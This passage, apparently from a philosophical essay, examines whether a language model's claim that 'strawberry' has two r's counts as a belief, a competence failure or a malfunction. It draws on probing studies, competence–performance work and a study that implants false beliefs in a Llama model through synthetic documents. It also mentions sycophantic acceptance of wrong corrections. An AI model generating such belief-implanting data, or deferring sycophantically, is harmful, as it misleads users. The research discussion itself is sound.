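In an invented example, suppose a model has a 60% probability of agreeing that "strawberry" has exactly two r's and a 20% probability of disagreeing, with the rest going to other replies. Its credence in that claim is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. If the probabilities are 45% and 30% when it is asked about exactly three r's, its credence in that claim is 60%. The two credences add up to 135%, although at most one of the claims can be true. Hofweber and colleagues would say that the model has credences but that they are incoherent. In the main letter-counting studies, models were asked for a number, so the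 results don't include these probabilities.

### Four standards for a belief inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein think behaviour alone is a poor guide to what a model believes, since a model can't really win or lose a bet. They propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth, a mark that separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. They give four standards for such a mark, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

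- Accuracy: on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer, the mark is mostly right.
- Coherence: the mark follows logic and doesn't depend on wording. If "strawberry has two r's" counts as true, "strawberry doesn't have two r's" must count as false.
- Uniformity: the same mark works for different subjects, such as spelling, cities and arithmetic.
- Use: the model relies on the mark when it produces text, so changing the mark changes what the model writes.

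The accuracy requirement applies to the mark as a whole, so this error alone doesn't rule out "two" as a belief. If the model held a false belief about "strawberry", the mark would be wrong there but could still be right about most things.

Coherence is hard to satisfy. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had trained to tell true statements from false ones. The probes were over 80% accurate on common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when sentences with "not" were added, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". They had apparently learned a feature that merely correlated with truth in the original sentences. Uniformity also looks hard to satisfy, since other researchers found that the mark for truth can differ even between closely related sentences about cities.

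The probes in the letter-counting studies don't meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standards because they were designed to detect a number, such as how often r occurs, and a model can contain that information without treating any statement about it as true. To apply the standards to "strawberry", researchers would first need a reliable probe for truth. They would then test it on the statements that the word has two r's and that it has three, and check whether changing what the probe detects also changes the model's answers.

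### Stability across samples and wordings

Behaviour provides more evidence, although it is patchy. If a model believes that "strawberry" has two r's, it should usually say so however the question is worded.

When Xu and Ma reworded their question, GPT-4o's accuracy changed, so its answers for some of the words must have depended on the phrasing. But they published totals across all the words, which don't show how much the answer for any one word varied. In other research, DeepSeek-V3 switched between "2" and "3" when asked repeatedly how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK". Most of the evidence about "strawberry" is screenshots and single runs.

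A better test would ask the question in many wordings and record the probability of each number, because random sampling can make a model's answer look less settled than it is. It would also need to include other words, since a model that answers "1" for nearly every word, as small Qwen and Gemma models did, gives stable answers without having a belief about any of those words.

### Coherence with the model's own spelling

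There is some evidence that models' direct answers contradict their own spelling. Johnson and Hyland-Wood report that most models answer "2" when asked directly, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o correctly answer "3" if the user first asks them to list the letters and then to count the r's in the list.

A person can also know how to spell "Mississippi" and be wrong about how many s's it has, because she has never compared the two. Her beliefs conflict, but she still holds both, and the conflict disappears once she counts. It would be strange for her to count the letters correctly with the word in front of her and still insist on the wrong total, as ChatGPT did in the exchange of August 2024.

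*Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) gives an example that is harder to classify. A reasoning model had to count the r's in the misspelling "strawberrry", which has four. It correctly listed their positions as 3, 8, 9 and 10. Yet it also spelled "strawberry" correctly, letter by letter, and said that this spelling has "two R's" instead of three.

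This may be a plain contradiction between a spelling and a count, but people also say that a word "has two r's" when they mean that it has a double r. The model's earlier output had raised the possibility that the user meant "strawberry" with two R's and had typed an extra one by accident, so the phrase makes sense as a remark about the double letter. If so, the statement was true. One sentence is therefore weak evidence of a belief, because we have to interpret it first, and that requires knowing how the model uses the same words elsewhere.

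### Use in further tasks

A belief should also affect answers to questions that don't ask for the count directly. The café owner's belief shows in what she orders. Similar questions for a model could include these:

| Question | Answer if the model relies on "two" | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I have two R tiles and all the other tiles I need. Can I spell "strawberry"? | Yes | No |
| Does "strawberry" have an even number of r's? | Yes | No |
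| How many letters are left if I delete every r from "strawberry"? | 8 | 7 |
| I am testing a program that counts letters. What should it return for r in "strawberry"? | 2 | 3 |

The main letter-counting studies contain no such test. The closest thing to evidence is the reasoning about "strawberrry", where the phrase "two R's" helped the model guess what the user had meant to type. However, that phrase is ambiguous.

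Smolin and Wilder's method would suit this problem. Researchers could take several hundred words in which a letter occurs two or three times, ask for each count in a dozen ways, and check whether one number per word predicts all the answers. If it did, an interpretationist would have good reason to say that the model has beliefs about letter counts. A representationalist might still hesitate, because the model could repeat the same faulty count for every question without ever storing the result. If the answers were inconsistent, "two" would be a reaction to one kind of question, and none of the accounts would count it as a belief about the word.

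### Response to evidence

People usually give up a belief when they see clear evidence against it, and a bare objection should have less effect. To test whether a model does the same, a researcher could respond to the answer "two" by asking whether the model is sure, wrongly claiming that there are four r's, or writing out the word with the r's numbered. A model whose belief responds to evidence would change its answer to "three" after seeing the numbered letters and keep "two" in the other cases. A model that merely tends to agree with users would also accept "four".

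The evidence on letter counts is a few conversations. ChatGPT repeated its wrong answer in some and abandoned it in others. The controlled experiments on how models respond to objections used questions about cities, and showed that the same model can be both too stubborn and too compliant. This pattern doesn't look like a belief responding to evidence, but people are also stubborn about some things and compliant about others.

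Philosophers disagree about how much it would matter if a model failed to revise its answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a view on which a belief must be one its holder can revise rationally. On this view, a model that kept saying "two" whatever anyone showed it wouldn't believe its answer. Hofweber and colleagues, by contrast, argue that norms for revising beliefs don't yet apply to present models, because without perception it is unclear what their evidence would be. This seems too cautious for letter counts, since a user who writes out "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y" has put all the relevant evidence into the conversation. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs in models must be stable over time, but think it may be reasonable to require some consistency within one conversation.

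### Misconceptions copied from people

Models also repeat common misconceptions, such as the claim that humans use only 10% of their brains. These are better candidates for false beliefs than wrong letter counts are. They have a clear source in the training text, and people have written about what would follow from them, so a model can learn to draw those consequences.

Andreas discusses an experiment with TruthfulQA, a set of questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, larger models gave more wrong answers than smaller ones, presumably because they had learned the common answers better. In letter counting, by contrast, larger models tend to make fewer mistakes.

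Even copied misconceptions depend on the role the model is playing. When the researchers presented the answers as the careful work of a "Professor Smith", the share of truthful answers rose from about 38% to 58%. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. The model evidently had access to some of the right answers but gave wrong ones when they suited the supposed author. So a claim can have a clear source and stable content without the model as a whole believing it.

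The same manipulation could help explain the "strawberry" error. If the model is copying a common statement, it should answer "three" more often when it plays a careful expert on spelling, even if it replies with only a number. If it lacks the information or can't count the letters in one pass, a new role shouldn't help unless it leads the model to spell out the word.

### Whether a trained-in "three" would be a belief

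By 2026, ChatGPT correctly answered that "strawberry" has three r's but still miscounted the r's in "cranberry". If it learned the "strawberry" answer in training, "three" could be more of a belief than its earlier answer, "two", was, or it could be an equally shallow response that happens to be right.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed tests of how deeply a model believes a claim. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One claim was that cakes are usually baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then tested whether the model used each claim in related tasks, held on to it when challenged, and represented it internally like a true statement. For the cake claim, for example, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven and checked which temperature it chose.

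The results depended on how they implanted the claim. Instructions in the prompt made the model act on the claim, but it often gave the claim up under pressure. Editing a few facts directly in the model's parameters worked poorly on all the tests. The best method was to train the model on 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if the claim were true. Claims implanted this way usually passed the tests unless they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

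Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents were an important reason for this success. A "three" learned from many different web pages about "strawberry" is therefore more likely to be a deep belief than one learned from a single question and answer. If the belief is shallow, the model would say "three" when asked for the count but might still accept that two R tiles are enough to spell the word.

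Whether a model uses an answer in related tasks is a better test for comparing "two" and "three" than whether the answer survives challenge. Implanted false claims about subjects such as cakes survived long reasoning, whereas "two" often disappears as soon as a model writes out the letters. By this measure, "two" is shallower than the false belief about cakes. But a model can check a letter count by spelling the word, and it can't check an oven temperature by reasoning. Spelling the word also supports "three", so that answer would survive the check even if it were shallow.

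A model can believe that "strawberry" has three r's without being able to count letters, so its mistake about "cranberry" doesn't show that it lacks this belief. Similarly, most people believe that water is H₂O because they have read it, and few of them could work out the formula of another liquid. But a correct answer isn't enough to show that the model has the belief, since a parrot can learn to say "three".

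### Whether tokenization rules out belief

A mistake with a mechanical cause can still express a belief, as research on human readers shows. Johnson and Hyland-Wood write that models never see the word and can't reason over it, because they receive only a number. People often conclude from this kind of explanation that no belief is involved, but that wouldn't follow even if tokenization fully explained the error.

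Psychologists have long studied a similar mistake in people, called the missing-letter effect. In the letter-detection task, people read a text and circle every instance of a certain letter. They miss many in very common words. For example, the t in "the" is harder to detect than the t in "rather" (Greenberg, Koriat and Vellutino, 1998).

Alice Healy argued in 1976 that readers miss letters in some words because the words are familiar. According to her unitization model, readers process letters, words and phrases at the same time, and when they recognize a familiar word as a unit, they stop processing its letters early. *Letter detection* (Healy, 1994) reviews further experiments and adds other influences, including how the letter sounds in the word and where the word is in the reader's field of vision.

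Researchers dispute the explanation. Koriat, Greenberg and Goldshmid (1991) attribute the effect to the grammatical role of words such as "the". In Hebrew, some of these words are single letters attached to the front of another word. Readers missed these letters more often than the first letters of equally common ordinary words, and the effect didn't extend to the other letters of the word. When a letter could be read either as a prefix or as part of the word itself, readers missed it more often if the context made it a prefix. Koriat and colleagues conclude that readers lose the letter after they have recognized the word, as they move from the structure of the sentence to its meaning.

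Simple inattention doesn't explain the missing-letter effect well. In *Mind wandering in text comprehension under dual-task conditions*, people whose minds had wandered detected fewer letters overall, but the effect stayed the same size. The paper suggests that a reader's representation of a word may lack detailed information about its letters, especially if the word is common and has a grammatical role. If so, paying more attention can't fully make up for the missing information.

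Now suppose a reader counts the t's in a paragraph. She misses the t in "the" three times and reports 11 when there are 14. She sincerely believes there are 11. She would bet on it and be surprised to learn the right number. The experiments measured which letters people circled and didn't ask what they believed. But the way her mind processes common words explains why her belief is false, and nobody would take it as a reason to doubt that she holds the belief.

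The comparison has limits. A reader's eyes take in every letter, and she can look again, whereas a model that receives "strawberry" as one token has no letters in its input. The effect is also strongest in short grammatical words, which "strawberry" is not. These differences affect how the mistake arises and how easily it can be corrected, but a process that hides letters can still produce a real belief about how many there are.

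A representation's history can also matter because it can determine what the representation is for. Fred Dretske holds that a state represents something only if it has the function of indicating it, and Hofweber and colleagues ask whether training has made truth the standard for a model's states. Tokenization explains why a particular answer is wrong, but this does not settle whether the answer expresses a belief, because a state that is supposed to be true can be false for many reasons, including bad input.

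The cause of an answer can also be evidence about belief. If "two" came from a habit of giving the same number for every word, it wouldn't express a belief about "strawberry", because the word wouldn't have influenced the answer. An error caused by tokenization could still express a belief. Two models could receive the same token and both answer "two" because they lack information about one of the r's. If one also ordered two R's for the café's sign and the other ordered three, only the first would be acting as though it believed its answer.

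## Whether the fault lies in competence, performance or a malfunction

A model that is asked how many r's are in "strawberry" and answers "two" may still be able to count them, whether or not it believes its answer. People often fail at things they can do, so one wrong answer doesn't show that the ability is missing. Linguists and psychologists describe such cases using the distinction between competence and performance, which comes from the study of grammar.

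### From grammar to machines

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky defined competence as a speaker's knowledge of a language and performance as the actual use of it. His theory describes an ideal speaker who knows the language perfectly and is free of memory limits, distractions and slips. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so it reflects competence only indirectly. Chomsky added that people can be wrong about the rules they follow. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT's assurance that it counted correctly is little evidence about how it counts.

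Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), applies the distinction to machines, which can fail at tasks that seem easier than ones they can do. He notes, for example, that systems able to solve college-level mathematics problems could fail at 1+1+1+1+1+1+1. He argues that before researchers conclude that a system lacks an ability, they should check whether something else kept it from showing that ability.

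He takes this method from work with infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. In puppet shows, they stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests they expected the objects to fall. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that could be because of their vocal tract. So researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the ability itself.

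Firestone's machine counterpart to Nim is a type of image-recognition network that had to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. All nine networks tested were at or near chance. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. The shapes were easy to see and the networks chose between the same two answers as people, which left few explanations for the failure other than a lack of competence.

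Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, adapt the distinction between competence and performance to language models without using the word "knowledge", which some critics would reserve for people. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They think researchers often suspect models of succeeding without competence but rarely consider that a model might fail despite having competence.

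Competence in this sense requires a general method. A model that looked up every sum in a memorized table wouldn't be competent at addition, but a model with a general method would be, even if it added differently from people. Similarly, a model that has only memorized that "strawberry" has three r's isn't competent at counting letters. This is why tests on new words matter, such as the made-up word that *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* includes among its examples of continuing trouble with spelling.

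Competence doesn't require a perfect score either. Millière (2024) warns in *Language Models as Models of Language* against expecting near-perfect accuracy from models while excusing people's mistakes as slips. Readers sometimes miss the t in "the", so an occasional miscount wouldn't show that a model can't count.

Millière also questions how well the distinction between competence and performance fits models. Many human failures come from temporary conditions that researchers can control for, and he doesn't think giving a model an unsuitable test is quite equivalent. He sees a closer parallel when several circuits inside a model compete to determine its output. The model can then do a computation without its output always reflecting it.

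### Three ways to fail despite competence

Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor in language models. One kind is auxiliary task demands, which are extra skills that a test requires. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested models by asking whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, and by comparing the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. Models often did better on the comparison, because the question also requires an explicit judgement about grammar.

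Another kind is a limit on how much computation the model can do when it answers. Writing out steps relaxes this limit, and so can extra computation that produces no text. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation many times before it produces a word. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the … were too big". The model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more. The question and the parameters were the same, so the mistake didn't show that the model was unable to solve the problem.

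The remaining kind is interference between mechanisms. One network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, developed a general method. But answers it had memorized earlier in training kept causing errors on new sums until further training removed those answers.

Millière and Rathkopf don't apply this scheme to counting letters in words. The following application goes beyond what they claim:

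| Auxiliary factor | Possible form in letter counting | How to remove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task demand | The model has to recover letters from multi-letter tokens | Give each letter its own token |
| Limit on computation | A direct answer allows no written steps | Let the model spell the word and keep a tally |
| Interference | Late layers favour a habitual number over a correct count | Remove the component that interferes |

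The limit on computation has the most support, since DeepSeek-R1 was far more accurate with reasoning than without it. But a model with dozens of layers should be able to add up the three r's in "strawberry". If computation is the problem here, the difficulty may be in retrieving the spelling. Models that spell out a word seem to go back to its token for each new letter, and a model that answers directly can't do this for all ten letters.

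Interference is harder to establish because the model must first have the correct count. Datta and colleagues believe it does, but their results also fit a simple preference for "1". Dai and Fan found a different pattern with rows of identical items. A probe's reading, rounded to a whole number, matched the true count 69% to 96% of the time in the early layers of six models, and clearly less often in the last layer. When they shifted the recorded count at every item from the middle layers onward, the answer moved in only three of the models, by 0.2 to 0.5 per item. It would have moved by 1 if it depended entirely on this record.

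This looks more like a signal that fades, or that the model only partly uses, than one that another mechanism overrides. A fading signal isn't interference in Millière and Rathkopf's sense.

### Tokenization as an obstacle or a limit

If a teacher prints a mathematics test too small for a good student to read, the student's low mark is no evidence about her mathematical ability. Tokenization may seem to be the same kind of obstacle, because a separate program removes the letters before the model does any computation.

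Firestone discusses a similar case in vision. Researchers can change a photograph of a cat so slightly that people notice nothing, yet an image-recognition network labels it a dog. The human eye may be unable to pick up such small changes, though some took the result as a sign that machines process images very differently from people. Other researchers put a filter modelled on the retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that still made the networks mislabel the image. Those changes made the cat look like a dog to people too, at least when they saw it briefly. Part of the apparent difference in processing therefore came from limits on what the eye picks up.

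Tokenization is arguably a limit of competence because it is a permanent part of the system. GPT-4o can't exchange its tokenizer the way the student can ask for a larger copy of the test. A model learns its embeddings for one vocabulary, and even the Qwen model that researchers converted to bytes needed further training. We also say that a colour-blind man lacks the ability to tell red from green, even though the cause is in his eyes.

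But permanence alone doesn't show whether a fault lies in competence or performance. A chimpanzee's vocal tract is permanent, and so are the memory limits that Chomsky left out of linguistic competence. Researchers could still treat the vocal tract as an obstacle because they could test for language without speech. A language model can be tested in a similar way, with text in which every letter has its own token.

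The results of that test are mixed. Single-letter tokens helped GPT-4o mini on random strings but didn't help Xu and Ma's models on words. The models' failures on this test are also weaker evidence of a missing ability than Nim's failures were, because Nim had lessons in sign language and the models had little practice with separated letters.

Millière and Rathkopf offer a more precise criterion. A cause of failure is auxiliary if it lies outside the parts and operations that explain the system's successes. When GPT-4o correctly counts the letters in a word without spelling it out, it relies on what it has learned about the letters in its tokens. If it gets "strawberry" wrong because that information is incomplete, the failure comes from a part that normally explains its success. Tokenization then helps explain why the competence is limited, and it isn't an auxiliary factor.

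The verdict changes if the ability in question is counting in general. A model can count the apples in a list without any information about how "apple" is spelled, so recovering letters from tokens is an extra demand. "How many r's are in strawberry?" tests both spelling and counting, so a model that fails may still be good at one of them.

### When the test is about analogy

In a dispute about analogies, much depends on which ability is being tested. In a letter-string analogy, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver must change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined an earlier claim that GPT-3 could match or outperform people on such problems.

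Lewis and Mitchell used what *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) calls counterfactual tasks, which change the usual conditions of a familiar task, for example by asking for arithmetic in base 9. A model with a general procedure should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10, while one that depends on familiar cases should do worse. The researchers shuffled up to 20 letters of the alphabet or replaced letters with symbols, and showed the new alphabet with each problem. On the simplest problems, people remained accurate but three GPT models became much worse. Lewis and Mitchell take this as evidence that the models lack the robustness of human analogy-making.

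In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) defend their original claim against an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell and a similar critique. One of their alphabets begins x y l k w b f z t n j. If "x y l k" becomes "x y l w", then "b f z t" should become "b f z n". They argue that solving this requires finding each letter's position in an unfamiliar list by counting, which models are known to do badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run programs, it used them to look up the positions and did about as well as people. Without programs, it did significantly worse. Of its errors with programs available, 46% followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

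GPT-4 without programs had to give only the answer, while the version with programs usually reasoned at length, so some of the improvement may come from the written steps rather than the ability to count. Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether their models could name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabets, and the models were generally right. Counting is therefore unlikely to be the whole difficulty when a problem only requires moving one place, although a full problem combines several such steps.

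Millière and Rathkopf use the dispute as an example of an auxiliary demand. People also have to keep track of positions, but this may affect them less because they can look back at the alphabet. This defence works because the test is about analogy. A question about the r's in "strawberry" tests counting as part of the ability, so a model that counts badly lacks part of the competence.

### Whether written steps and code reveal an ability

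Millière and Rathkopf compare a model that reasons in writing to a student who can't solve a problem in her head but succeeds with pen and paper. The paper only stored her intermediate results, so we wouldn't say that it taught her mathematics.

Spelling out "strawberry" and keeping a tally is similar. The instruction to do so is the same for every word and contains no information about "strawberry" in particular. It does supply a method, but reasoning models often use this method without being told.

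When a model counts letters correctly by writing out the steps, this shows that it can count letters in writing, but not that it could have produced the number directly if something hadn't blocked it. Mental arithmetic is similarly a separate skill from written arithmetic, and someone can be good at written multiplication without it.

A model can also miscount when it works in steps. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) prints a transcript in which a model first claims that "strawberry" has eight letters and misspells it. It then spells the word correctly and numbers all ten letters, with the r's at 3, 8 and 9, but concludes that there are 2 r's. By then, it had the separate letters in front of it and plenty of room for further steps, so neither tokenization nor a lack of computation is a good explanation. A habitual answer may have interfered, or the model may never have counted the r's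 in its list, but one transcript can't show which.

When the model uses code, Python does the counting. A correct result therefore shows that the model knows what to count, but not that it could count the letters itself, even in writing.

Retraining is harder to classify. Firestone describes image-recognition networks that classified a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Networks trained on pictures in which texture was useless learned to classify by shape. Firestone concludes that the networks had always been able to use shape but their earlier training hadn't required it. It seems more accurate to say that they could learn to use shape, since the networks with the original training still went by texture. If ideal conditions could include new training, a network would be competent at anything it could learn. Fine-tuning a model on letter counts therefore can't show that it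 had the ability before.

### What counts as the system

Researchers also have to decide where a mechanism begins and ends. According to Millière and Rathkopf, this choice depends partly on what they want to explain. For letter counting, there are three natural choices, and the verdicts differ:

| System | What it does to answer | Reasonable verdict for a capable model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One pass through the layers | Produces the number directly from the word's tokens | Limited competence, weakest when letters repeat |
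| The model with its written steps | Spells the word, compares letters and keeps a tally | Competent for ordinary words, with occasional errors |
| The model with tools | Writes a program and copies the word into it | Competent for almost any text |

Many disagreements about whether models "can count letters" may come from people judging different systems. Someone studying what a model computes internally has good reason to judge the model on a single pass, while a ChatGPT user cares about the whole product, including any steps or tools it uses.

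We usually credit people with abilities that take them several seconds to use. Firestone recommends making comparisons fairer by giving people the machine's constraints. In one experiment, people had to label meaningless-looking images using only the labels available to an image-recognition network, and they agreed with the network more often than chance. A fair human equivalent of a direct letter count would be asking people how many s's are in "Mississippi" and making them answer immediately, without seeing the word or spelling it under their breath. Some would probably get it wrong, but we wouldn't conclude that they can't count.

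### Whether anything malfunctioned

A malfunction is the failure of a part to do what it was designed or trained to do. A kitchen scale malfunctions if it shows 200 grams for a 300-gram bag of flour, but not if it can't weigh a pinch of saffron because it shows only whole grams.

The tokenizer worked as intended. Its purpose is to shorten text in a way that software can reverse, not to give the model information about spelling.

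Suppression of a correct count would be a better candidate for a malfunction. It would clearly be a fault by the designers' aims, since OpenAI wants ChatGPT to answer correctly. But so would every wrong answer, even to questions the model has no ability to answer, so this standard can't separate malfunctions from other errors. Nor did anyone design a part of the model to count letters. Datta and colleagues suggest that any letter skills these models have may have emerged as a side effect of training.

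The training objective gives a more useful standard. Initial training penalizes a model by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the information in the early layers would justify giving the correct count a probability of 90%, but the late layers reduce this to 20%. The penalty rises from 0.11 to 1.61. Late layers that regularly did this would be working against what they were trained to do, which could reasonably be called a malfunction. Training should tend to correct the fault, unless questions about letters are too rare in the training text.

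A preference for "1" can look similar without being a fault by this standard. Suppose that a count of one is four times as common in training text as a count of two, and that the model's information about a word favours two by a factor of 3. The odds of two against one are then

(1/4) × 3 = 3/4

which makes the probability of two about 43%, so "1" is still the better guess. On a test where one and two are equally common, the same information would make two 75% likely. A model that kept its old preference would often be wrong on that test, although its late layers were doing what training had shaped them to do. The numbers are invented, but Datta and colleagues did use a balanced test, and the preference for "1" that they found could have this origin.

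Later training on human ratings complicates this, because raters presumably reward correct counts even when the count is unusual. Suppressing a correct count would then go against both kinds of training. Even so, nothing in the model breaks between a word it counts correctly and one it gets wrong, since its parameters are the same for both. The woman with a migraine differs in this respect, because she can normally find the word "spoon". A corrupted parameter file would be a much clearer malfunction.

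### What each diagnosis predicts

The diagnoses can overlap. A model that can't count letters may also form a false belief about a word, and interference that blocks a competence may also be a malfunction. The table shows what to expect if one diagnosis is the main explanation for the answer "two". Its predictions for missing competence apply to the model together with its written steps. A single pass could still lack the competence even if the model counts correctly in writing.

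| Observation | False belief | Missing competence | Blocked competence | Malfunction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The question in other words | "Two" each time | Continued errors, perhaps with other numbers | Correct if the wording avoids the obstacle | Errors whenever the answer depends on the faulty part |
| Related questions, such as whether two R tiles are enough | Answers that fit "two" | No consistent pattern | Some answers that fit "three" | Answers that fit "three" if they bypass the faulty part |
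| Many unfamiliar words | No general pattern of errors, since the belief is about "strawberry" | Frequent errors | Frequent errors until the obstacle is gone | Frequent errors if all the words depend on the faulty part |
| A written spelling and tally | A change to "three", as when a person counts and revises a belief | A misspelled word or a miscounted list | The correct count | The correct count if the steps bypass the faulty part |
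| Removal of a late component | No general improvement | No general improvement | Correct counts for many words, if interference was the obstacle | Correct counts for many words, if the component was the faulty part |
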